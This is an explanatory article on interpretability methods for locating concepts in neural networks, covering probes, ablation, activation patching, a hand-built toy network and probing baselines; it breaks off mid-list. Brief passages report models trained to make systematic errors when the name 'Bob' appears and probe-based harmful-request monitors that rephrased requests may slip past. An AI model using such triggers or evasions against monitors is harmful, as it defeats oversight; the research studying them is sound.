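# Locating concepts in neural networks when their input is altered, rerouted or missing

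## What it means to locate a concept in a network

A neural network computes its output in many intermediate steps, and training, rather than a programmer, determines what each step does. Interpretability research tries to explain these steps. One of its most common results is the location claim, in which a researcher names the site in the network that holds a particular concept. A concept is any property of the input or the situation, such as the number of objects in an image or the country a question is about. A site is a layer, a position in the input, a component, or a direction within one of these.

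Tests used to locate a concept in a network can point to the wrong place. A site may pass a test because the information entered the network there, passed through on its way elsewhere, or left behind a copy that no later step uses. These cases look much alike on ordinary inputs, but start to differ when someone alters the input, supplies the same information in another way, or leaves it out.

### Layers, positions and the residual stream

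Most of the networks relevant here are transformers, the design behind current language models and many models that also accept images. A transformer processes a sequence of positions. In text, each position holds a token, which is a word or part of one. A model that accepts images often cuts the picture into small patches and gives these their own positions in the same sequence. Each position starts with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. For text, this vector is the token's embedding, which the network looks up in a table with one entry per token.

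A stack of layers then changes these vectors step by step. The intermediate numbers for a given input are called activations, unlike the weights, which are fixed after training and stay the same for every input. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what comes next.

Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes how much to draw on that position and each earlier one, mixes their information in those proportions, and adds the result to the current position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that separate sets of weights determine which positions a head draws on and what it carries over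 from them. A head can therefore draw heavily on the word "Paris" but carry over only part of the information at that position.

The feed-forward part processes each position separately. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's methods, explains that researchers often think of it as a memory with keys and values, in which one set of weights detects a pattern in the vector and a second set adds whatever training has associated with that pattern. In this view, the weights store the fact that Paris is in France, and a feed-forward layer adds "France" to a vector that already contains "Paris".

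Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each computes something and adds it. If *x*ₗ stands for the vectors that arrive at layer *l*, then, leaving aside some rescaling steps,

*x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*ₗ + Attention(*x*ₗ) + FeedForward(*x*ₗ + Attention(*x*ₗ)).

The residual stream at each position is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying the current sum by a matrix of weights, and "writes" to it by adding a result back in. The stream itself does no processing, and each layer affects later layers only through what it adds to the stream.

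What a layer writes to the stream stays there until a later layer writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components clear out old information this way, but the design does not guarantee it. A word's identity can therefore stay readable at its position long after the last component that used it. This persistence causes much of the trouble with location claims. The stream can also hold many things at once, because layers can write to different directions in the vector without disturbing one another. Many concepts may therefore share a location such as "layer 12, final position", which makes it a rather coarse address.

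### Reading, removing and replacing

The oldest of the three families of method reads activations. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a concept from the activations at one site. The researcher runs the network on many labelled inputs, records the vector at the site each time, fits the classifier to some of these records and tests it on the rest. This does not change the network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced a version in which the prediction is softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the recorded vector, the probe learns *W* and *b*, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The paper compared probes to thermometers at many places in the model. A probe measures whether the concept is decodable, meaning that a classifier of that kind can recover it. *When Answer Decodability Is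 Not a Decision* (2026) describes decodability as a property of a reader, which here is the probe. Neither high nor low accuracy settles whether the network represents the concept at that site. The network and the probe learn separately and for different purposes, so the probe's success leaves open whether the network uses what the probe found, as Belinkov (2021) stressed in *Probing Classifiers*.

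There is also a mathematical reason why the presence of information about a concept cannot show where the concept is located in a network. If *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then *Z* cannot carry more information about *X* than *Y* does. No layer therefore has more information about a concept than the input had. A photograph of a lion already contains all the information about lions that the last layer will extract from it. The layers can, however, change the format of that information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with the same image file printed as raw computer code. The code has at least as much information, but the picture is much easier for a person to use.

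Ablation removes a site's contribution and measures how the output changes. The researcher sets the activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to a value from another input, and then checks, for example, how far the score of the correct answer falls. A large fall does not prove that the concept was at that site, because activations carry many kinds of information at once. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of the unfinished sentence "The Colosseum is in". The activations it produces reflect that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a fact about a location. Ablation hurts performance if the site matters for any of these. The score may also hardly change even though the site is involved, if another component can do the same job.

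Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the network on one prompt, the donor run, stores the activation at a site, and copies it into a run on a different prompt. With "The Louvre is in" as donor and "The Colosseum is in" as the second prompt, the researcher measures how far the patch moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris". This tests only the effect of the difference between the two prompts. An Italian donor prompt about the Colosseum would pick out sites that deal with the language of the text, and the pair "in the city of" and "in the country of" would pick out sites that determine which attribute of the landmark the network retrieves. Patching from a working run into a spoiled one tests whether the site is sufficient to restore the answer, while patching in the other direction tests whether the site is necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither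 result implies the other. A large effect shows only that the difference between the two prompts acts through the site, which does not establish that the site stores the fact.

### Four claims behind one sentence

A network is given the prompt "Anna is spending the week in Paris. The official language of the country she is visiting is". The right continuation is "French", which depends on a country the prompt never names. Here is one way a network could arrive at it, with invented layer numbers.

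The embedding at the position of "Paris" identifies the city. An attention head in layer 5 copies the city's identity to the final position. A feed-forward layer in layer 9 then maps the city to its country at that position. From then on, the residual stream there has one value along a particular direction for Paris, Lyon and Marseille, and another for Rome and Milan. Another feed-forward layer, in layer 15, combines this value with the request for a language and raises the score of "French".

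Suppose a researcher says that the network "encodes the country" at some site. This could mean any of the following, and in this network the answer is different for each.

| Claim | What it asserts about a site | Where it holds in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source: the information enters here | The network gets its information about the concept from this part of the input, or from this stored knowledge | The token "Paris", together with the link from Paris to France in the weights of layer 9 |
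| Route: the information passes through here | The information travels through this site on its way to the output | The attention head in layer 5 |
| Representation: the concept is represented here | The state at this site varies with the concept, and later computation uses it as standing for the concept | The country direction at the final position, after layer 9 |
| Use: the concept is used here | The component at this site reads that state and changes the output accordingly | The feed-forward layer in layer 15 |

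The table does not include the position of "Paris" in the last layer. The stream there still contains the city, and a probe with enough labelled examples could learn to predict the country from it, but the network no longer uses it.

The design of a transformer doesn't force this order of steps either. The network could instead convert the city to the country at the position of "Paris". The representation of the country would then first appear there, and the head would have to act later and carry the country instead of the city. Both networks would answer "French", so nobody can tell them apart from this answer alone. Whether something counts as a route or a representation also depends on the question. The output of the head in layer 5 is a representation of the *city*, and it counts as only a route because the researcher asked about the country.

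*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation", and sorts the usages into three levels. At the loosest level, any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. At the middle level, where most probing studies operate, the information must also bear on the system's goals or be in a format that later stages could use. At the strictest level, the state must actually affect what happens downstream. The paper does not rank these levels, since each serves its own kind of research. But someone who wants to know which part of a network to change needs the strictest usage, because there is no point in changing a state that has no effect on anything.

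Other strict definitions are similar. According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active when the model processes instances of the concept, and if removing or manipulating it eliminates or changes the concept's role in the prediction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar account by the philosopher Harding, which requires that a pattern of activations carry information about a property and that the system use this information for its task. The paper objects that tying a representation to one task makes the resulting claims less general. Probes test whether the information is present, while ablation and patching test whether a state has a causal effect, which does not by itself show what the state represents. No single method covers both requirements, so it makes sense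 to follow the advice in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) and state exactly which evidence supports each claim about a component's role.

### What happens when the input changes

Whether a location claim still applies when the input is altered, rerouted or missing depends on what the claim refers to. In the intact condition, the prompt says that Anna is in Paris, and the concept's information arrives through its usual channel. An altered prompt might say that she is in Lyon, which changes the city but not the country. In a rerouted condition, the same information comes through another channel, such as the phrase "the city with the Eiffel Tower" or a photograph of the tower. A claim that the country direction at the final position represents the country implies that this direction still has its French value in the rerouted condition, whereas a claim about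 the position of the word "Paris" no longer applies because the prompt doesn't contain that word.

In the absent condition, the prompt never mentions where Anna is. The network will still give some language the highest score, and the state at the final position may look just as it does for France. The loosest notion of representation is little help in deciding whether that state represents a country because, as Baker and colleagues note about hallucination, it is unclear what such a state could be carrying information about. The stricter notions allow that it does represent one, because a state can have the effects appropriate to France even if nothing in the input warrants them.

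The answers matter most to people who intend to intervene at the site they find, such as those who edit models. Editing methods such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change individual facts by changing weights at sites found with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that knowing where information is located does not reveal how a network computes it, and that the same information may be present in many components, depending on the input. If the network relies on a site for only one phrasing of a question, an edit there could leave the old fact in place for every other phrasing.

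Steering a model means adding a direction *v*, at some strength α, to its activations to make it, for example, more polite or more inclined to refuse. If the output changes with α, *v* is what *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls a control handle. This does not by itself show that the model has an internal variable for politeness, or that *v* is that variable. The direction may mix several concepts, other directions may work equally well, and the added vector may affect the output through a path that the network's own computation does not use. Conversely, a concept can be decodable at a site where steering achieves little. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes this gap as documented in several domains.

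An auditor may want to use a probe as an ongoing alarm for harmful requests. A probe that has learned the concept should detect a harmful request however someone words it. *False Sense of Security* (2025) suggests that probes that fail on unfamiliar data may have learned typical wording instead, in which case they may miss a rephrased request. An auditor who tests the probe only on the kind of input used to train it cannot tell whether it has learned the concept or the wording.

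## Predicting the results before testing: a small worked network

Nobody knows in advance where a trained network represents a concept, so we have no known answer to check against when a test points to the wrong site. If we set a network's weights by hand, we can work out on paper what each test should find.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used a small network that adds three numbers to show that a probe can perfectly recover a value from a site that has no effect on the output. Site P holds the sum of the first two numbers, site Q the sum of all three, and site R the last number alone. Only Q feeds the output. On the input 1, 2, 3, a researcher who probes P and R will find a 3 at each, which suggests that the network first adds 1 + 2, then 3 + 3. If it did, replacing P's value with the one from a run on 4, 5, 6 would change the answer from 6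 to 9 + 3 = 12. The answer stays at 6. Because the researcher worked out the expected answer before the test, this result clearly rules out the two-step hypothesis.

The network below applies the same idea to information that can arrive through a second channel, or not at all.

### The network and its three conditions

The concept *c* is +1 or −1, equally often. Suppose a user asks about an animal, with +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. Input A is the usual channel, say a photo. Input B is another channel, say a caption, and is normally empty, which counts as 0. Input Z is a context cue, such as whether the user mentions a lead or a litter tray, and it agrees with *c* in 90% of cases. Layer 1 leaves A, B and Z in place and writes a new value F next to them:

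F = A + B, or F = Z if A and B are both 0.

The output is the sign of F, where +1 means "dog". In the intact condition, A = *c* and B = 0. In the rerouted condition, A = 0 and B = *c*. In the absent condition, A and B are both 0, and the researcher scores the results against the value they withheld, the animal in the photo they didn't send.

### What probes find

The first table gives the accuracy of the best possible probe at each site, trained and tested within a single condition. Chance is 50%.

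| Site | Intact | Rerouted | Absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Z | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| F | 100% | 100% | 90% |

A and F tie in the intact condition. Z also does well there, even though the network does not use Z whenever a photo or caption is present.

In the absent condition, Z alone gives the same 90% as F, so F contains nothing about the animal beyond what the user's wording gave away. The network has filled in the missing input with a guess, as real models sometimes do, and the output step uses this guess just as it would use a value from a photo.

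The table also depends on probing each site separately. A linear probe that reads A, B and Z together can compute the sign of A + B + ½Z, which is correct in 100%, 100% and 90% of cases. These scores match those for F, even though layer 1 hasn't computed anything yet, because the probe does the addition itself. A researcher who probes whole layers would therefore see no difference between the input and the output of layer 1.

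### What patching finds

The second table shows what happens to the output when a researcher copies the value at one site from a donor run. The donor run comes from the same condition but has a different value at that site. A dash means the site is always 0 in that condition, so no such donor exists.

| Patched site | Intact | Rerouted | Absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, before layer 1 | Flips | – | – |
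| B, before layer 1 | – | Flips | – |
| Z, before layer 1 | No change | No change | Flips |
| A, after layer 1 | No change | – | – |
| B, after layer 1 | – | No change | – |
| Z, after layer 1 | No change | No change | No change |
| F, after layer 1 | Flips | Flips | Flips |

The site that controls the output is different in every condition before layer 1, but it is always F after layer 1. A can still be decoded perfectly after layer 1 in the intact condition, as can B in the rerouted condition, but neither affects the output any more.

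The restriction on donors matters. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts and circuits, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) mention a common argument for patching, that it only gives components values they would take on some input. The combination of values may still be unrealistic. If a researcher copies A = +1 from an intact run into a rerouted run with B = −1, F becomes 0, which happens in none of the three conditions and leaves the output undefined. Copying A from an intact run into an absent run turns it into an intact run, so A would control the output, but this would not show how the network handles a missing photo. Ablation has the opposite problem. Setting A to zero in an intact run turns it into an absent run, and the network still answers correctly 90% of the time because Z acts as a backup.

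Trained networks also have sites like A after layer 1, where decoding works and patching does not. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted linear probes that predict people's birth years from activations in Llama-2-7B, a language model. They then patched the direction each probe found, using a donor run about a person with a known birth year, and measured the squared error between the model's answer and the donor's decade. Patching the direction from the most accurate probe left the error at 13.7, the same as with no patch. A probe with a penalty on large weights predicted birth years less accurately, but patching its direction reduced the error to 7.1.

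The reason is that the researcher has to choose a direction within the site's vector. Without a penalty, regression gives each principal direction (one of the uncorrelated axes along which the activations vary) a weight of

covariance with the concept ÷ variance of the activations.

A direction along which the activations barely vary can get a very large weight from a tiny chance correlation. Emneby and colleagues measured prediction error on the same 8,000 prompts they used for fitting, so some of the first probe's apparent accuracy may be overfitting. But they found the same gap in a small transformer for which they could list every possible input up to a certain length, which rules out sampling noise there. The toy network's tables are a best case, because each site is a single number and this problem can't arise.

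### What the intact condition leaves open

A second network ignores B and Z and sets F = A. In the intact condition, its probing and patching results are identical to the first network's. But its F only copies the input from the photo channel, so if the user sends a caption instead, F is 0 and the accuracy of a probe on it drops to 50%. Tests in the intact condition alone therefore cannot distinguish a site that represents the animal from one that repeats the source.

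Repeating the intact experiment with more examples won't distinguish the two networks, since both would give the same results every time. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about a translation model that may rely on gender directly or on professions as a proxy for it. Both readings are reproducible, so telling them apart requires testing unfamiliar inputs, where their predictions differ. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly vary the input to an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". They suggest replacing only "Nobel" in one set of prompts and only "Peace" in another to see which component depends on which word.

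Testing the rerouted condition also requires a fixed probe. Suppose a network computes F = A − B. F is then *c* in the intact condition and −*c* in the rerouted condition, and a probe trained separately for each condition scores 100% in both. A probe frozen after training on intact runs would be wrong on every rerouted run, which shows that F does not represent the animal consistently.

### Separating the concept from the answer

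F in the original network passes all these tests, but it might still encode the network's answer rather than the animal, because F always has the same sign as the output.

We can test this by adding an instruction *s* that is +1 for "name the animal" and −1 for "name the other animal", and making the output the sign of *s* × F. F still depends on *c*, but the output now depends on *s* too. If the two instructions are equally common and unrelated to the animal, a probe on F in the intact condition predicts the animal with 100% accuracy and the output with 50%. In a rival network where F holds the answer, these numbers are reversed. The equal split matters because if *s* were +1 in 90% of runs, F would predict the output 90% of the time.

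Patching can also distinguish the two networks, but only with the right donor run. The original run has a photo of a dog and the instruction to name the animal. The donor run has a photo of a cat and the instruction to name the other animal, so both runs output "dog". Copying F from the donor into the original run changes the output to "cat" if F represents the animal, but leaves it as "dog" if F holds the answer. A donor run with a cat and the *same* instruction would change the output to "cat" in both networks, so it couldn't distinguish them.

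The result also depends on the type of probe. If the site contains both the answer and *s*, a nonlinear probe can multiply them to recover the animal, even though the network never represents it there. A linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) reports a similar problem in a small trained model. Nonlinear probes indicated that the model represented an irrelevant variable, but linear probes and the paper's own causal method found no evidence of it.

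Sandhaeger, Omejc and colleagues (2023) used this kind of control on people in *Abstract perceptual choice signals during action-linked decisions in the human brain*. They recorded magnetic brain signals while 33 participants judged whether moving dots contained downward motion. A cue on each trial determined which hand meant "yes", so the choice did not predict the movement. They could decode the choice independently of both the dots and the hand. A decoder trained on trials where participants knew the mapping in advance also worked on trials where they learned it only after seeing the dots, and vice versa. This is strong evidence for a choice signal separate from those for the dots and the hand movement.

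In language models, the "other animal" may be a deliberately wrong answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes usually still tracked the correct answer, especially in the middle layers. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), which replicated the experiment, explains that the probes were trained only on prompts without "Bob", so they could not have learned to correct for the name.

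An experiment can also keep the output fixed and vary the concept. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) had a vision-language model write the sentence "This is a photo of a Y" while instructed to imagine some other object X. The activations moved towards the direction for X across the second half of the network. The sentence was the same every time, so its wording cannot explain the movement.

Mueller and colleagues apply the patching version to multiple-choice questions. They suppose that a model first finds the position of the correct choice and then looks up its letter. Their donor prompts change the position, the letters, or both. If a site represents the position, the patched model should give the letter at the donor's position in its own prompt. If the site represents the answer's letter, the model should give the donor's letter. On a set of school science questions, a method that learns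 which directions to patch matched the first prediction in up to 88% of cases for Gemma-2 2B and 84% for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over the kinds of donor. It matched the second in up to 94% and 99%. Both variables seem to exist in these models. A researcher who changed only the position could have confused them, because both predictions would then be the same letter.

A design may separate several hypotheses but fail to test whether the copied activations already hold the answer. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asked what Tim loves. The donor prompt rearranged the pairs and asked about Ann, who was now second in the list and loved pie. Copying the final position's activations from the donor into the original prompt should produce "jam" if they hold a place in the list, "ale"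 if they hold the name Ann, and "pie" if they hold a pointer to the word "pie". But "pie" was also the donor's answer, so the model would also produce it if the activations held the answer itself, ready for output. The paper notes this problem and needed a separate experiment to resolve it.

A probe that seems to detect a model's final answer may only be detecting the next word. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* examined models that mention several candidates in their written reasoning before choosing one. Just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate with 96.6% accuracy, but a probe for the final answer reached only 22.1%, against a chance level of 18.6%. With a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to decode than the next mention, so researchers have to check this in each new setting.

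### Writing the predictions down

A researcher can easily explain almost any of these results afterwards. If F fails in the rerouted condition, they can say they only ever meant the representation of *photographed* animals. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting numerical thresholds before the analysis so that nobody can quietly weaken a failed claim in this way. According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), this matters more when experiments are easy to run, because researchers can keep trying configurations until one works, and readers will never see the others. That paper is about experiments on the behaviour of AI agents, but trying another layer or another donor is just as easy.

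A real network will not score a perfect 100%, so the thresholds need some slack. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* required, among other things, that accuracy for the next mention exceed chance by at least 15 percentage points on at least 150 examples. One of its datasets had only 61 suitable examples, so the researchers switched to a fallback set they had also chosen in advance. The plan should also specify when a test doesn't count. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists each of its predictions as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never counts an unscoreable result as a pass or a failure.

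For the claim that F represents the animal, the researcher should write down the following, with *s* balanced in every condition and one probe on F, trained on intact runs and then frozen:

- Intact: the probe predicts the animal almost perfectly and the output at chance. Patching A before layer 1 flips the output, and patching A after layer 1 does nothing. Patching F from a donor with the other animal flips the output even if the donor's instruction is also different.
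- Rerouted: the same probe still predicts the animal almost perfectly, while A is at chance. B now controls the output before layer 1, and F still does after it. If the probe falls to chance, F depends on the photo channel and the claim is false.
- Absent: the probe agrees with Z on every run, and with the withheld animal on about 90% of them. Z controls the output before layer 1 and F after it. If the probe does clearly better than 90%, information about the animal has leaked into the input and the condition is not really absent.

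## Using a probe without mistaking the input for the representation

To probe a network for a concept, a researcher chooses the sites, trains a probe at each one, and checks how much of the probe's accuracy the input alone would explain. *Represented but misread* (2026), a good example of current practice, looked for information about a text's authorship in the activations of language models. It trained a linear probe at every layer, at the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. For testing, it held out all texts from the same source together, so a probe couldn't do well just by recognising a source from its training data. It also repeated the procedure with shuffled labels, which should reduce accuracy to chance unless something has leaked between the training and test data.

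The study also trained four input-only baselines, which predict the concept without the network's activations. One used short sequences of characters, another used words and word pairs, and a third used 14 surface statistics such as text length and punctuation. The fourth was a probe on the average of the text's input embeddings, before any layer had processed them. A probe has to beat baselines like these before its accuracy can be evidence about the network's own processing.

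### The input sets the limit

Let *C* be the concept, *X* the input and *H* the activations at a site. The mutual information I(*C*; *X*) is the number of bits by which knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the concept. If the network computes *H* from *X* alone, then the data-processing inequality holds:

I(*C*; *H*) ≤ I(*C*; *X*).

This is the rule behind the earlier point that no layer has more information about a concept than the input had. To see why it holds, we can add up what *X* and *H* together reveal about *C* in two different orders:

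I(*C*; *X*) + I(*C*; *H* | *X*) = I(*C*; *H*) + I(*C*; *X* | *H*).

The second term on the left is what *H* adds about *C* for someone who already knows *X*. It is zero, because that person could compute *H* by running the network. The second term on the right can't be negative, so I(*C*; *H*) is at most I(*C*; *X*).

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the activations of BERT, an early transformer, hold exactly as much information about grammar as the input sentence does. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so someone could in principle recover the sentence from them. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well sentences predict grammar, but reveal nothing about BERT.

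Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the inequality but conclude that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure, because it ignores how much work it takes to read the information. They therefore measure how well a particular family of probes, such as all linear ones, can predict the concept. If *R* is whatever the probe sees, the remaining uncertainty is

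U(*C* | *R*) = min E[−log *f*(*C* | *R*)],

where the minimum is over all probes *f* in the family. The usable information in *R* is the amount by which seeing *R* reduces this uncertainty. Unlike mutual information, it can increase from one layer to the next. A probe can therefore show that the network has made information about the input easier to read, but not that the network has created any.

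Real probes also learn from limited data, which can make the inequality seem to fail. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same embedding in every context. BERT's activations identify the word, so they can't hold less information about its part of speech than the fastText embedding does. Yet the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training probes on a finite dataset. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) later proposed a measure that depends on what the reader of the data already knows. Processing can add information under this measure, which is closer to what probing studies find in practice.

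### Knowledge stored in the weights

In terms of mutual information, "Paris" completely determines the country, because Paris always goes with France. But the name doesn't state the country, so a text classifier can only use this link if it has seen Paris with the right label.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe and a word-based classifier to tell French cities from Italian ones, using Paris, Lyon, Rome and Milan, then tests both on Marseille and Naples. The classifier has never seen these names and has to guess. The probe may succeed, because the network's weights already connect Marseille with France. Its success would be consistent with the inequality, since I(*C*; *X*) measures what an ideal reader who knows every such link could infer from the input. It would also show that the network supplied knowledge missing from the labelled examples. The researcher should still run the same test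 on the input embeddings, because they are also learned weights and training may already have placed French cities close together.

The limit changes when a researcher compares networks with different weights. Suppose three copies of a model have each learned a different secret word, and all three receive the same prompt. The prompt contains no information about which word a copy has learned, so I(*C*; *X*) = 0, but the activations may reveal the word. If *W* denotes the weights, the limit becomes I(*C*; *H*) ≤ I(*C*; *X*, *W*).

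### Random labels and selectivity

A powerful enough probe can learn almost any task from activations that preserve the input. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own learning rather than from the representation. They studied part-of-speech tagging with 45 possible tags in ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so if "run" gets tag 12, it has tag 12 in every sentence. Because the tags are random, the probe has to memorise them word by word. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

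| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise nearly the whole vocabulary. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer scored higher than the second on real tags (97.2% against 96.6%) but had lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's small lead may only reflect that the word's identity is easier to read there.

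High selectivity makes it unlikely that the probe has just memorised a word list, but it doesn't show that the network has done anything useful. A classifier given only a word's spelling could learn that words ending in "-ly" are usually adverbs, and it would do much better on real tags than on random ones. Control tasks therefore can't replace an input-only baseline.

Pimentel and colleagues also objected to penalising memorisation, since knowing a language involves remembering many words. They recommended using the most accurate probe available. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used prompts to get the tags from the model itself. This method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. The small gap made it look like the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questioned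 the assumption that a representation can't contain the information for a random task. A representation that identifies the word does contain it, because the word determines the random tag.

Later methods tried to account for the probe's complexity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels, so a representation scores well if a simple probe can learn the concept from it. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers can game either accuracy or complexity on its own and should report the trade-off between them. *Represented but misread* uses linear probes and a check with random labels, both simple parts of this tradition. Its check tests something different from Hewitt and Liang's, because shuffling the labels breaks the fixed link between a word and its label, and the probe can't memorise anything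 that would help on new texts.

### Adding the activations to the baseline

Hewitt and colleagues point out that subtracting a baseline's accuracy from a probe's fails when the baseline and the probed site contain different information. Suppose half the words in a language are usually nouns, the other half are usually verbs, and every word switches roles 10% of the time. A site holds +1 if a word is unexpectedly a noun, −1 if it is unexpectedly a verb, and 0 otherwise. A baseline that sees only the word is right 90% of the time. A probe that sees only the site gets all the exceptions and half of the other cases right, for an accuracy of 55%. Subtraction gives −35 points, even though the site holds exactly the information that the word lacks.

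Conditional probing gives the probe both. If *B* is the baseline, such as the word's embedding, the score is

Perf(*B*, *H*) − Perf(*B*, 0),

where the second probe gets zeros in place of the activations. In the example, this is 100 − 90 = 10 points.

Conditional probing changed a conclusion about where RoBERTa, a 12-layer successor to BERT, holds part-of-speech information. Under simple subtraction, this information appeared to fade in later layers. With conditional probing, only the part already available from the word's embedding faded, while the part that depended on context lasted into much deeper layers. A researcher who relied on subtraction would have placed the concept too early, because the score partly reflected the input. For named entities and sentiment, however, the correction did not change the pattern across layers.

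Conditional probing only removes information that the chosen baseline contains. In the earlier example about Anna's trip to Paris, the network copies the city to the final position in layer 5 and works out the country in layer 9. With enough labelled cities, a probe at that position would learn to predict the country from the copied city. At layer 5, it would therefore beat a baseline given only the final word, and the network would seem to have worked out the country four layers early. A baseline given the whole prompt would make this mistake less likely.

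Recent studies often use several baselines of this kind, and probes on activations sometimes clearly beat them. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading surface cues, the probes were right 79% of the time about the aspect the cues targeted. A classifier based on short word sequences and one based on sentence embeddings from a separate model each reached about 62%. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) trained probes to predict how important each step of a model's written reasoning is, and these beat a regression on surface features by a large margin.

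The first of these results is stronger evidence than a similar gap on ordinary requests would be, because the misleading cues hurt any classifier that relies on them. The probe may still use some other correlate that no baseline covers. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) built probes to rely on spurious correlations instead of the intended concept, and these were nearly as accurate as standard probes.

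### Concepts the network has no use for

A concept may be decodable even if the network never needed it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, they used only the roughly 70,000 pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally many pairs with mixed tenses. They then trained probes to distinguish past from present in other sentences. In one recurrent network, the probe reached 82.8% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed-tense training, against a chance level of 50%.

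Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word embeddings. When the researchers started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy on the same type of network, trained on the full dataset, fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even then, the probe's accuracy depended little on whether tense had been useful.

To rule out any hidden use for the concept, the researchers also invented a task in which the network had to check whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. The "c" had nothing to do with the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden layers retained less information about the "c".

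This control shows that training a network for a task doesn't remove information the task doesn't need. Researchers can't use it to test whether a particular large language model uses tense, because they would have to retrain the model on text where tense never varies. The networks were also small and not transformers. Ravichander and colleagues suggested intervening on the activations instead, and patching experiments have since found sites where a concept can be decoded but changing the activations doesn't affect the output.

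### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeated the exercise on a BERT model with random weights. It averaged the activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews, then tested the main directions of variation in every layer for correlation with the review's sentiment. Some correlations had a *p*-value below 0.05, and a simple probe also achieved nontrivial accuracy.

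The paper deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests and says that these correlations would probably not survive it. The probe is a harder case because a random network doesn't destroy the information in its input. The average of random word vectors still depends on whether a review contains "dreadful" or "wonderful", and a probe can learn to tell the two apart.

To deal with this, the paper recommends running the same analysis on *B* random networks and computing

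*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (*B* + 1).

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper tried this with 100 random networks on three probing tasks:

- **Sentiment.** Every layer of the trained BERT was well above random guessing, but none was significantly better than the random networks.
- **Part of speech.** Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks.
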